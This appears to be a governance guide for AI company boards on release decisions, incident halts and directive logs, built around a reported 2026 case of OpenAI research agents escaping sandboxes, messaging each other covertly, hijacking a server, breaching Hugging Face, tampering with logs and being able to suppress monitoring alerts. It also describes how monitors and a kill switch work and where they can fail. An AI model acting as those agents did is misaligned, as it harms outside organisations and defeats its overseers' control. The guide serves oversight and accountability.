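If the company releases the model now, the expected loss is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. The test would catch the flaw in 80% of the cases where it exists, so it saves $80 million on average. The delay costs $40 million, and the 11.4% chance of an alarm, true or false, adds an average of about $14 million, for a total of about $54 million. Waiting is therefore worth about $26 million.

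To find how good the test has to be, let *s* be the share of flaws it catches. In millions of dollars, the delay pays if:

100 × *s* > 40 + 120 × (0.02 × *s* + 0.98 × 0.10)

This holds if *s* is above about 53%. The test would need to catch only 41% of flaws if it never raised false alarms, and 77% if it raised them for 30% of sound models. False alarms matter this much because the model is probably sound, so most alarms will be false.

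The test is also worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision. With the original figures, an alarm raises the chance of a flaw from 2% to 14%, and a clean result lowers it to just under 0.5%. If management would release the model even after an alarm, the test wastes $40 million. Before directors agree to wait for the result, they should therefore ask what management will do if it is bad.

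The answer depends most on the chance that the flaw exists:

| Chance of a flaw | Expected loss if released now | Saved by the test | Cost of delay and alarms | Net value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $25 million | $20 million | $52 million | −$32 million |
| 1% | $50 million | $40 million | $53 million | −$13 million |
| 2% | $100 million | $80 million | $54 million | +$26 million |
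| 5% | $250 million | $200 million | $56 million | +$144 million |

Delaying the release becomes worthwhile once the probability of failure reaches about 1.3%. Nobody can estimate the chance of a new kind of failure precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%, so directors can't decide from this calculation alone, but they can use it to identify which assumption they disagree about.

### What the sum leaves out

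The example includes everyone's losses, but a company's own accounts would include only the losses it bears. If the developer expected to pay only a tenth of the $5 billion, its expected loss would be $10 million, and even a perfect test would look too expensive. Under the mission-only rule, OpenAI's directors should count the full harm to outsiders, and count lost revenue only as far as it hurts the mission.

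A company can compensate customers for a failed service, but it can't compensate for a large number of deaths or undo a permanent loss of control over an AI system. For risks like these, a committee may reasonably set a maximum probability it will accept, whatever delaying the release costs.

The calculation also assumes that the test is equally likely to detect every flaw. A model that can hide its capabilities, as Astra did when testers told it to, might pass because of the same ability that makes it dangerous. A new test may also miss the same flaws as the earlier ones, in which case passing it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

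Delaying a release also has risks. Staff may keep using the model internally, a less careful competitor may launch first, and people who defend computer systems go without a tool that could help them. Releasing the model to fewer people, as OpenAI chose to do with Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, can provide some of the benefits and some of the missing evidence. But it doesn't help much if the main danger is what the model does by itself.

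Finally, management supplies most of the numbers. An executive who wants to launch can put the chance of a flaw at 1% and the cost of delay at $60 million, and the calculation will come out in favour of release. The committee can make this harder by asking the testers to estimate the risk before anyone tells them what a delay would cost.

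## Ordering a halt and remediation after an incident

A committee usually hears about an incident after the harm has begun, so staff on call have to give the first order to stop. The committee then decides what else must stop, who investigates, what management must repair and when work may resume.

### Seven steps from halt to restart

1. Stop the activity. Staff halt it on suspicion. If they can't tell which model or test is responsible, they halt every one that might be.
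2. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the logs, the agents' messages and the model itself before anyone rebuilds a damaged system.
3. Notify those affected. Another organisation can't replace its stolen passwords until it knows about the theft, so the first notice should go out before the full explanation is ready.
4. Appoint an investigator who does not report to the team involved. The team has to answer questions, but it shouldn't judge its own decisions.
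5. Order repairs. Each one needs an owner and a deadline, and together they have to deal with the cause of the failure as well as the damage.
6. Set the conditions for restarting. The committee should do this before engineers finish the repairs, because afterwards it will be tempting to accept whatever they have managed to do.
7. Verify. Someone who did not make the repairs tries to cause the failure again, before the restart and again some weeks after it.

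Stopping work should be much easier than restarting it. Any engineer on call should be able to halt a test without permission, even though some of the halted tests will turn out to be harmless. After a serious incident, the manager whose project is waiting should not be able to restart the work alone.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models in a test called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, gives the dates below. The last column shows which escalation rules would have applied if they had been in place.

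| Date | What happened | What staff did at the time | Rule requiring escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in separate sandboxes began leaving each other messages on a shared server | No response on record | Containment |
| About 26 May | Agents got onto the internet without permission, and some used strangers' accounts to create a repository on Hugging Face | A team noticed the messages and some of the internet access | Containment; effects outside the company |
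| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but advised that stopping the test was not required | Containment; repetition, if a second sighting counts |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents crashed the server | Responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, saved its storage and cancelled the agents' access | Containment; repetition, as above |
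| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | Nobody had turned on the monitors that read a model's reasoning | Missing monitor |
| 8–10 July | Agents built a new message board and got back onto the internet | No response on record | Containment; repetition |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No response on record | Effects outside the company |

An escalation rule works only if someone knows its condition has been met. On three of these dates, staff knew enough to escalate. A team had seen forbidden internet access by about 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. Responders found the message board on 27 June, and on 5 July they found that agents had taken over the server. Staff could also have discovered that a monitor was missing on 7 July if someone had kept a list of which tests ran without one.

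OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or what it meant, although responders had identified it a week earlier. If staff had been required to report every loss of containment to one named person, that person would have known about all three sightings and could have connected them.

A company might write its rule on repetition to apply only when a fault returns after management has reported it fixed. That rule would not have applied on 27 June, because nobody had tried to fix the message board. A rule that applies whenever someone sees the fault a second time would be safer.

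The decision to restart on 7 July most needed a second opinion. Staff had fixed the security weaknesses they knew about and told the server software's maker about one of them, but they had not changed the models. OpenAI had trained its research model during the weeks when agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. A day after the restart, agents running that model set up a new board by a different method. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company later concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (how the models behaved) as of security.

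Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the technical report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts part of this, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hindsight makes the sequence look clearer than it was. Research agents misbehave often, and Not For Private Gain quotes an employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This frequency may explain why the responders on 27 June were not alarmed, but it is also a reason for fixed rules, since people stop noticing what they see often.

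### What the directors knew

It is not public whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about these events before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee oversees the investigation, but that statement covers only the committee's role after the attack.

The technical report adds little. It says teams "reported regularly" to executives during the response, but OpenAI doesn't give the date when directors were told. The report's final paragraph says the repairs and the investigation "have been subject to review" through OpenAI's usual safety governance, which includes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the SSC. The report doesn't describe anything the SSC asked for, changed or refused.

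Telling the committee earlier might not have prevented the attack. Directors told on 27 June that experts saw no need to stop the test would probably have accepted that advice. By 5 July they could have asked a simpler question, which was why tests should resume within two days when agents had just taken over a server. They could have requested a written answer without understanding the technical fault.

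### Discovery and notification

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to realise that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems led responders to ExploitGym, but at first they saw no connection with Hugging Face.

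OpenAI's responders found the connection to the Hugging Face attack because they had preserved evidence. They discovered login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored on an outside service. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because its attacker had stolen them. If staff had deleted the files to clean up, both companies might have gone on investigating the same attack separately.

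OpenAI disclosed the July attack quickly once it knew, telling Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Its agents had also got into four other services, which Fortune does not name. OpenAI found no evidence linking the May activity on Hugging Face to the July attack, but its technical report does not mention notifying Hugging Face of that activity at the time.

After the attack, the company began reviewing its models' past activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That number doesn't measure how serious each case was, but it suggests that investigators should search old records for the same behaviour as well as examine the incident that came to light.

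### Stopping every copy of a model

OpenAI's halt in July took several steps over nine days. On 20 July responders stopped ExploitGym, blocked it from running again and cut off outside network access for research work of the same type. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more version, which had little traffic.

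So a director who asked on 24 July whether everything was off could have received an honest but wrong answer. The gap caused no known damage, but a more dangerous model could have done a lot of damage in that time.

Stopping a model also doesn't remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained control of the server using material the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI then rebuilt the affected systems and moved copies of the research model into restricted storage, which also preserved the evidence.

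To carry out an order to halt, a company therefore needs:

- an inventory of every running job, with the model it uses and the person responsible;
- a way to stop each job that does not depend on the researchers' own code;
- a list of where copies of the model are stored and who can start them;
- a search for jobs that are missing from the inventory;
- somebody on duty with the authority to use all this at night and at weekends.

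On 9 November OpenAI announced a system that provides the first two. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as connected to every research job that uses a model's output, including training and testing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number, which ties it to an approved safety case.
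2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks the number with Control Room.
3. A person or a monitoring system sends an order to stop, and Control Room marks the number as stopped.
4. The software then refuses further requests from that job. The researcher's program may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model.

OpenAI's Control Room system takes at most 35 seconds to stop a model, because it stores permissions briefly to cope with the number of requests. According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, OpenAI put the stop switch in the smaller set of central systems that run the models because research code is scattered and changes often. If Control Room itself fails, those systems refuse all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule applied at first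 only to research on the most advanced models, with the rest to follow within days, and that OpenAI keeps checking for models running outside the system.

All of this comes from OpenAI's own description. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not released independent test results, or figures on how often it has used the switch and how many stops were false alarms. The committee could check part of this with little effort by picking a running job at random, ordering a stop and timing it. It should also find out who approves the safety cases, because registration does little more than produce a list if research teams approve their own.

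The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop a job, but OpenAI's delays in June and July came before that decision. On 27 June responders knew which test was causing the trouble but had decided to let it run, so Control Room would not have helped them. Two other parts of OpenAI's August plan address this better: the 30-minute rule for pausing after an alert, and a feature still in development that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

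OpenAI also promised to decide who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve "restoration", meaning the restart. The plan doesn't mention a role for the board in any of these decisions. Directors can reasonably let staff decide when to pause work and isolate systems, but a committee with an approval right over safety should claim the decision to restart after a serious incident.

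### Who investigated, and what they were asked

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its main findings, and invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. The three stated that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

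Their report ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's, and was in some ways more critical of the company. It also found that the agents had tried to tamper with logs while working out how to cheat in the test, according to a summary under the same title by Greenblatt (2026). Logs are poor evidence if the model under investigation can change them, so a company should keep a copy where no model can access it.

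The investigation was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues list a longer period, starting on 26 June. Both periods leave out May, when staff first saw the messages. The investigation also covered the behaviour of agents, not employees, so the report should not be expected to explain why responders advised against stopping on 27 June or who approved the restart.

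OpenAI's report doesn't explain this either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing its process for responding to such incidents, so management is examining its own employees' decisions.

METR has since argued for fuller investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks they should cover, among other things, whether agents deceived people, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would fix the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a shorter inquiry could establish the basic facts first. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’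 behavior* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, has to an airline. The reader blamed OpenAI, not the researchers, for the restrictive terms.

These criticisms are about who sets the questions. Three people with six days could not have covered everything, and OpenAI deserves some credit for letting them publish. But management chose the period under review, which excluded most of management's own decisions. The SSC could have chosen a longer period or appointed someone else to interview the responders and their managers. It may have done so, but no account of its oversight is public.

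### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI announced several pauses after the attack. They covered different work, and some of them overlapped.

| What OpenAI paused | When it announced the pause | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | 7 August | Staff moved each job to a more secure environment, starting with safety research |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | 18 August | OpenAI strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring |
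| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 18 August | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, after saying it wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | Late September | OpenAI attacked its own defences, repaired what it found and restarted on 1 October |

OpenAI made all these announcements as a company. Neither its post of 18 August nor press accounts of the September pause mention the board or the SSC. The board may have had a role, but nobody has documented one.

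A pause is also narrower than it sounds. In August, smaller training runs, tests and work on customer products continued. Continuing some work makes sense, because a company that stops everything can't test its repairs. But directors who hear that training has paused should ask for a list of what is still running.

The September pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a configuration error gave a model in training limited access to the internet. (NDTV's syndicated article *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the date as 2 September, but the later date fits the 11-day pause that OpenAI describes.) The incident came 23 days after the largest run had restarted, though it is not clear that the same run was involved. Whatever OpenAI required before restarting in August, its research systems were still not secure enough to keep a model offline.

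The third restart was based on better evidence. In July, staff had repaired the faults they knew about. In September, OpenAI had teams of its own agents look for a way out, and they found one. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company had kept a few connections for tasks such as logging and identity checks. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. So some of the connections that helped staff monitor the models were also possible escape routes.

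OpenAI also reported that its agents had found no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors, according to The Tribune. There could still be a route that is hard to use, or one that is easy to use but visible to the monitors. An honest tester probably could not claim more than this. OpenAI also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, so it did not rely on this finding alone. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains that the models practise on stored copies of web pages.

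OpenAI plans to keep internet access off until it judges its safeguards sufficient, but it hasn't published what would count as sufficient or who will decide. Management has an interest in judging them sufficient once the restriction starts to hold back its models. The SSC could fix this now by requiring, for example, that an outside team spend a month trying to break out and fail, and that the committee itself approve restoring access.

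On 22 October METR and Redwood said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, NDTV reported. Training had resumed three weeks earlier. The report doesn't establish when they found the flaws or whether OpenAI had fixed them by the restart, so it doesn't prove that the restart was premature. But a committee would want the outside reviewers' results before it agrees to resume training.

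OpenAI had handled an earlier and smaller case more gradually. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that took unwanted actions during limited use by staff. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring, then restored access to a limited group. This comes close to the full procedure. However, when the new monitor pauses a session, the user can decide that the alarm was false and carry on. That is convenient for minor alarms, but the user is the wrong person to make this decision because they want the work finished.

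### What the replay of the attack can show

In October OpenAI ran its new monitors on the agents' recorded activity to test whether they would have caught the July attack. In the test, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, Business Today reported.

OpenAI's monitoring system has three layers: lightweight detectors scan a model's internal activity for worrying patterns, other models then examine its reasoning and actions, and a person sees only the most serious cases. OpenAI isn't sure that the detectors recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the next layer, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. This is a sensible precaution, and a committee could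 ask how many problems the sample has turned up. If it regularly finds some, the detectors are probably missing about twenty times as many.

The replay is good evidence that the monitors recognise this attack. If they had missed it, OpenAI would have learned that its main repair had failed, so the test was worth running. But it leaves several things open:

- The company built the monitors after studying the attack, much as a student might prepare for an exam with the questions in hand.
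- Recorded agents can't react. Agents that knew about the monitors might have hidden their plans.
- An alert stops nothing unless someone acts on it. The security tool on 27 June also raised an alert.
- A monitor that sounds an alarm constantly would pass the same test, so the result means little without the rate of false alarms.

Diario TI also notes that no independent party has published a check of the result. The September escape is stronger evidence because the monitors flagged it during the training run, even though the monitoring team had not studied it in advance.

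Even so, two successes are weak evidence of reliability. A monitor that missed 30% of escapes would catch two out of two about half the time. Outsiders also can't count the escapes that nobody noticed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also covers tests on simulated attacks, audits of ordinary activity and deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors, which together should give a better idea of how reliable the monitors are.

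To test the monitoring independently, a committee could ask outsiders to write about twenty new escape attempts and keep them secret from the monitoring team. Staff would run these at random times without warning the people on call. The committee would then learn how many attempts the monitors caught, how long people took to respond and whether they stopped the model. The test would take some staff time and disrupt a few experiments, but this is little compared with the effort of the monitoring itself.

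### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Not For Private Gain points out that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in 2026, after staff accidentally left them outside a sandbox. The campaign considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. OpenAI's agents broke through the kind of barriers that Anthropic and Meta had failed to put up.

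Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches went back to April, up to three months before the public heard of them. In mid-August the company said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But on 31 August Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

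No public account describes Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust taking part in those decisions. Management must tell the board about serious breaches of Anthropic's policy, but a badly configured test could give a model access to someone else's computers without breaching that policy. Requiring management to also report incidents with effects outside the company would close that gap.

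Much less is public about Meta's case. Meta has not disclosed how long the access lasted, what it stopped or whether its directors heard about it. Not For Private Gain mentions no similar incident at Google, which may have contained its models better or may not have looked as hard. Of the roughly 100 organisations OpenAI has notified, it identified most only after searching its past records, so directors at the other companies should ask whether their staff have done the same.

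## Recording directives

A directive log is a running record of the formal orders a board or its committee gives to management. It tracks each order until someone shows that management has carried it out, whereas minutes describe a single meeting. No frontier developer appears to have published such a log.

Writing a directive down forces everyone to agree on what it requires. Suppose a committee agrees that a model "should be retested before launch". The chair thinks the launch must wait for the results, while the manager thinks the tests only need to have started. Neither discovers the misunderstanding until the model is in use. They would have noticed it if someone had read the exact directive aloud before the meeting ended.

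The log also gives members something to check at the next meeting, which matters most when a committee's membership changes. Paul Christiano, for example, joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) while the company was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack. Without a record, a new member has to rely on colleagues' memories to learn what the committee has already ordered.

A written record of directives lets a director who demanded a halt prove it if something later goes wrong. It also shows which directors attended three meetings without asking about an overdue repair. Delaware judges have drawn conclusions from what board minutes contain and what they omit. Investigators need records too, because even honest witnesses remember the same conversation differently.

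### What each entry needs

| Field | What the committee writes down | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that brought the matter to the committee, and when the committee heard | Nobody can tell whether the warning came late |
| Evidence | The documents and witnesses it relied on, and what it asked for but did not get | Readers judge directors by facts they never had |
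| Alternatives | The other options members considered, and why they rejected them | A careless choice looks the same as a considered one |
| Order | What management must do or stop doing, in words a stranger could apply | Each side remembers its own version |
| Legal basis | The clause of the mandate or contract that gives the committee this power | Management disputes whether it had to obey |
| Owner | One named person, with a deputy | Everyone assumes somebody else is doing it |
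| Deadline | A date for each part of the order | Nobody can call the work overdue |
| Test for closure | The result that would show the repair works, chosen before the repair begins | Whatever engineers manage to do becomes the standard |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, and why | An apparently unanimous decision hides a warning |
| Management's response | Whether it accepts, what it objects to, and when it answered | Silence passes for consent |
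| Closure | Who checked the work, what they found, and when the committee accepted it | The order lapses without anyone deciding to end it |

The log should also include requests for information that hold up a release. At OpenAI, such requests have delayed releases more often than formal orders have, so a log of orders alone would miss most of the committee's influence.

Someone who works for the committee should keep the log, because a directive's owner who can edit it can also move a deadline. Corrections should be added with the original text left in place. The log, like the company's technical logs, should also be out of reach of the AI models. According to the Associated Press, California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

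### A specimen directive and a bad one

In this invented example, an AI agent gets out of a coding test, and the developer's safety committee meets the next day.

- Number and date: Directive 7, issued at 18:30 on 4 March 2027.
- Trigger: loss of containment. On 3 March an agent running Model K left its sandbox and spent six hours reading files on another team's storage server. The committee's chair heard at 09:10 on 4 March.
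- Evidence: the second version of the incident summary, the server's logs, and a conversation with the two engineers on call. Nobody could yet say whether the agent had copied anything.
- Alternatives: the committee considered letting the tests continue with extra monitoring, but nobody could explain how the agent had got out. It also considered halting all work on Model K, but most of that work used computers with no network connection.
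- Order: management must stop every test in which Model K can reach a network, and must close the route the agent used. It may not restart these tests without the committee's written consent.
- Legal basis: clause 4 of the committee's mandate, which allows it to halt testing.
- Owner: the head of research infrastructure. The head of security is the deputy.
- Deadline: 20:00 on 4 March for the halt, and 25 March for the repair.
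- Test for closure: outside testers make 20 different attempts to get Model K out of the sandbox. All must fail, and the monitor must flag each one within ten minutes.
- Dissent: one member wanted to halt all work on Model K, because there might be other routes out.
- Management's response: accepted at 19:15 on 4 March. Management expected a three-week delay and asked to exempt one test. The committee refused, because that test used the same server.
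- Closure: engineers delivered the repair on 25 March, but on 31 March the testers' thirteenth attempt succeeded. Engineers delivered a second repair on 12 April. The testers made 20 new attempts by 23 April, all of which failed and set off the monitor in time. The committee closed the directive on 27 April.

A bad record of the same decision might read: "The committee discussed the recent sandbox issue. Management to strengthen monitoring." A year later, a reader could learn the following from each record.

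| Question | From the specimen | From the bad version |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | An agent left its sandbox and read another team's files | There was an "issue" |
| What did the directors know? | Three sources, and one important gap | No record |
| What had to stop? | Every test of Model K with network access | Nothing |
| Who was responsible? | The head of research infrastructure | "Management" |
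| Was the work on time? | The first repair was, but a working one came 18 days late | There was no deadline to miss |
| Did the repair work? | The second one passed 20 attempts | No record |
| Did anyone want to go further? | Yes, one member | No record |

In the bad version, the board also orders the wrong repair. Better monitoring might have caught the next escape sooner, but it would have left the route out open. Management could have complied the next morning by adding one alert, without pausing the tests. The directors could then have believed for months that they had dealt with the problem, even though nobody had been dishonest.

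The specimen does not prove that the sandbox was safe. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, all 20 would still fail about 12% of the time. Readers can calculate this only because the log gives the number of attempts.

### Shareholders and section 220

Shareholders can inspect a company's books and records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, and often do so before suing to find out whether they have a case. Courts at first gave them formal documents such as minutes, but gradually allowed access to emails too, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the right by defining what counts as books and records.

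The definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, starts with basic documents such as the company's charter and bylaws. The important items for a safety committee are the minutes of board and committee meetings, records of board or committee actions, and the materials directors received in connection with those actions. Perkins Coie notes that the list also includes directors' and officers' independence questionnaires.

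A directive is an action by the committee, so its log entry would almost certainly count. A progress report that directors received but did not act on is less certain to count, because it may not be connected with any action. The minutes of the meeting where they received it would still count, but they might mention the report only briefly.

The shareholder must ask in good faith and for a proper purpose, and must describe the records with reasonable precision. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing needs a credible basis for suspecting it. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) explains that if the company has no minutes of a board or committee meeting, a judge may order it to produce other records that are the "functional equivalent" of minutes. According to Plural Policy's synopsis of the bill, these records must be necessary and essential for the shareholder's purpose.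 If a committee gave an order by phone and kept no minutes, for example, the company might have to produce the members' messages discussing the order.

In an opinion from the Delaware Courts, the judge accepted a shareholder's well-pleaded facts as true because the company had failed to take part in the case in good faith. The shareholder won nearly all the records he wanted, including substitutes for the missing ones.

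Otherwise, a shareholder who wants emails and text messages must show a compelling need and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the particular records are necessary and essential, according to the law firm RLF (2025). Cooley wondered whether judges would apply this exception so generously that it would undo the new limits.

Before the change, shareholders could similarly get emails by showing that the formal documents were inadequate, for example because the company had not kept proper ones, as Mondaq's *The Basics on Books and Records and SB 21* describes. The amended law still penalizes a company for having no minutes, but does less about minutes that are complete but uninformative. A company could write "the committee discussed safety" after every meeting and hold the real discussion by email. A shareholder would then have to meet the high standard of proof to read the emails.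 Directors who want to protect themselves from lawsuits therefore have a legal reason to keep minutes, but less reason to make them useful.

Companies can also limit what shareholders do with the records. In *Tiger v. Boast Apparel*, Delaware's Supreme Court held that the records carried "no presumption of confidentiality", according to Delaware Lawyer (2020). The amended law lets a company set reasonable limits on their use and distribution, and redact passages unrelated to the shareholder's purpose. The company can also require that any complaint based on the records treat all of them as part of the complaint, so that a judge can read the whole log and not only the most damaging entries.

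Section 220 is probably little help to anyone who wants the SSC's records, because the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which has no shareholders. An investor in OpenAI Group could ask for the minutes of that company's board, which might mention an order from the SSC, but would have difficulty getting the committee's own log. Anthropic's safety and risk committee belongs to the company itself, so its shareholders don't have this problem.

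### Attorneys general, regulators and opponents in court

Public authorities can demand much more. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the Hugging Face attack. The subpoena defines OpenAI to include the Foundation and board members, so it appears to cover the SSC. Its 16 requests include:

- all materials on policies, procedures and oversight meant to keep model evaluations safe, including concerns that these were lacking;
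- the name of every employee, officer or agent who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, with the related documents;
- all materials on how OpenAI discovered the attack.

OpenAI must supply earlier versions of each document as well as the current one. If a document no longer exists, the company must state who destroyed it, when, how and why. If someone quietly softened a directive after an accident, the company might therefore have to produce both versions.

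A subpoena doesn't guarantee an answer. California served one on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In the state's lawsuit of 16 November, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would keep doing so.

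If California's description is right, the state had seen few internal records of any kind, let alone the SSC's. The lawsuit gives it another way to get them, because parties to a case can demand relevant documents from each other and ask the judge to enforce the demand. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation, which is a defendant alongside OpenAI Group, so California can seek the committee's records from the Foundation.

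Federal investigators have similar powers. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company, says that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give certain records to the AI Office, which supervises them, when it asks.

### Legal privilege

A company can withhold some records under legal privilege, which in American law mainly covers confidential communications seeking or giving legal advice. A related rule protects material that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither rule makes the underlying facts secret. If an agent escaped from its sandbox, the company can't hide the escape by emailing the logs to a lawyer, though it may be able to withhold the lawyer's opinion about who could sue.

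A directive is mostly a management instruction, so the committee should assume that outsiders will eventually read it. If members need legal advice on whether an incident is reportable, they should keep it in a separate document and record in the log only that they received it. Otherwise the company will have to redact the entry, and outside readers may suspect that the redacted text is worse than it is.

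Claiming privilege also creates a record. Alabama's subpoena requires OpenAI to list each document it withholds or redacts, with the date, subject, author and recipients, and the reason for claiming privilege. An investigator could learn from such a list that the committee discussed an incident on a certain day, but not what anyone said. Courts can also override privilege. In a 2014 case about bribery allegations at Walmart, Delaware's Supreme Court upheld an order giving a shareholder privileged documents because there was good cause to disclose them.

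Attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, which may cause problems when a committee in one organisation oversees another. If the SSC used OpenAI Group's lawyers, the company might claim the right to decide whether the committee could show their advice to an attorney general. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. A committee that may need to act against management should have its own lawyers.

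### How long to keep the log

Neither the EU code nor California's SB 53 clearly requires a company to keep a board's safety orders for a fixed period. The code's Safety and Security chapter has two retention periods:

- ten years after a model goes on the market, for technical documentation, including descriptions of its evaluations and safeguards;
- five years for information about serious incidents, counted from the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later.

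Signatories must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their assessment and reduction of systemic risk, so they can show the AI Office that they followed the code. An order to halt a model seems to be a key decision, but the code sets no retention period for this duty. If the order followed a serious incident, the five-year rule would probably apply.

Under SB 53's narrower rule, a developer may redact sensitive information from documents the law requires it to publish, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule does not cover a directive that was never part of such a document.

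A company could sensibly keep every entry in its log for ten years after the model it concerns goes out of use, since entries take up almost no space. It must also stop deleting relevant records once it expects a lawsuit or an investigation. Automatic deletion can destroy evidence before anyone thinks to stop it, so staff should copy any message that contains or changes an order into the log the same day.

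### What has become public about OpenAI's committee

The SSC's two formal delays became public because Elon Musk's lawsuit went to trial. Not For Private Gain cites two pages of the transcript where Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, mentioned them. If Musk had settled, outsiders might still not know that the committee had delayed anything.

Testimony is also a poor substitute for a record. Kolter's full phrase was that the committee "sort of formally requested" the delays. He may just have been speaking loosely, as people often do in court, but there should be no doubt about whether an order was formal.

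OpenAI's agreement with California should provide a more regular source of information. Under paragraph 17 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for the first one. Besides figures on the SSC's resources and an account of how it heard about incidents, the campaign wanted OpenAI to disclose:

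- how the company interprets "safety and security", with the wording of the contract that gives the SSC its approval right;
- when and how the SSC had required safeguards or delayed or halted releases, and what part it played in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack;
- what the committee did when it heard about incidents;
- the board's written consent of September 2024 on the SSC's authority.

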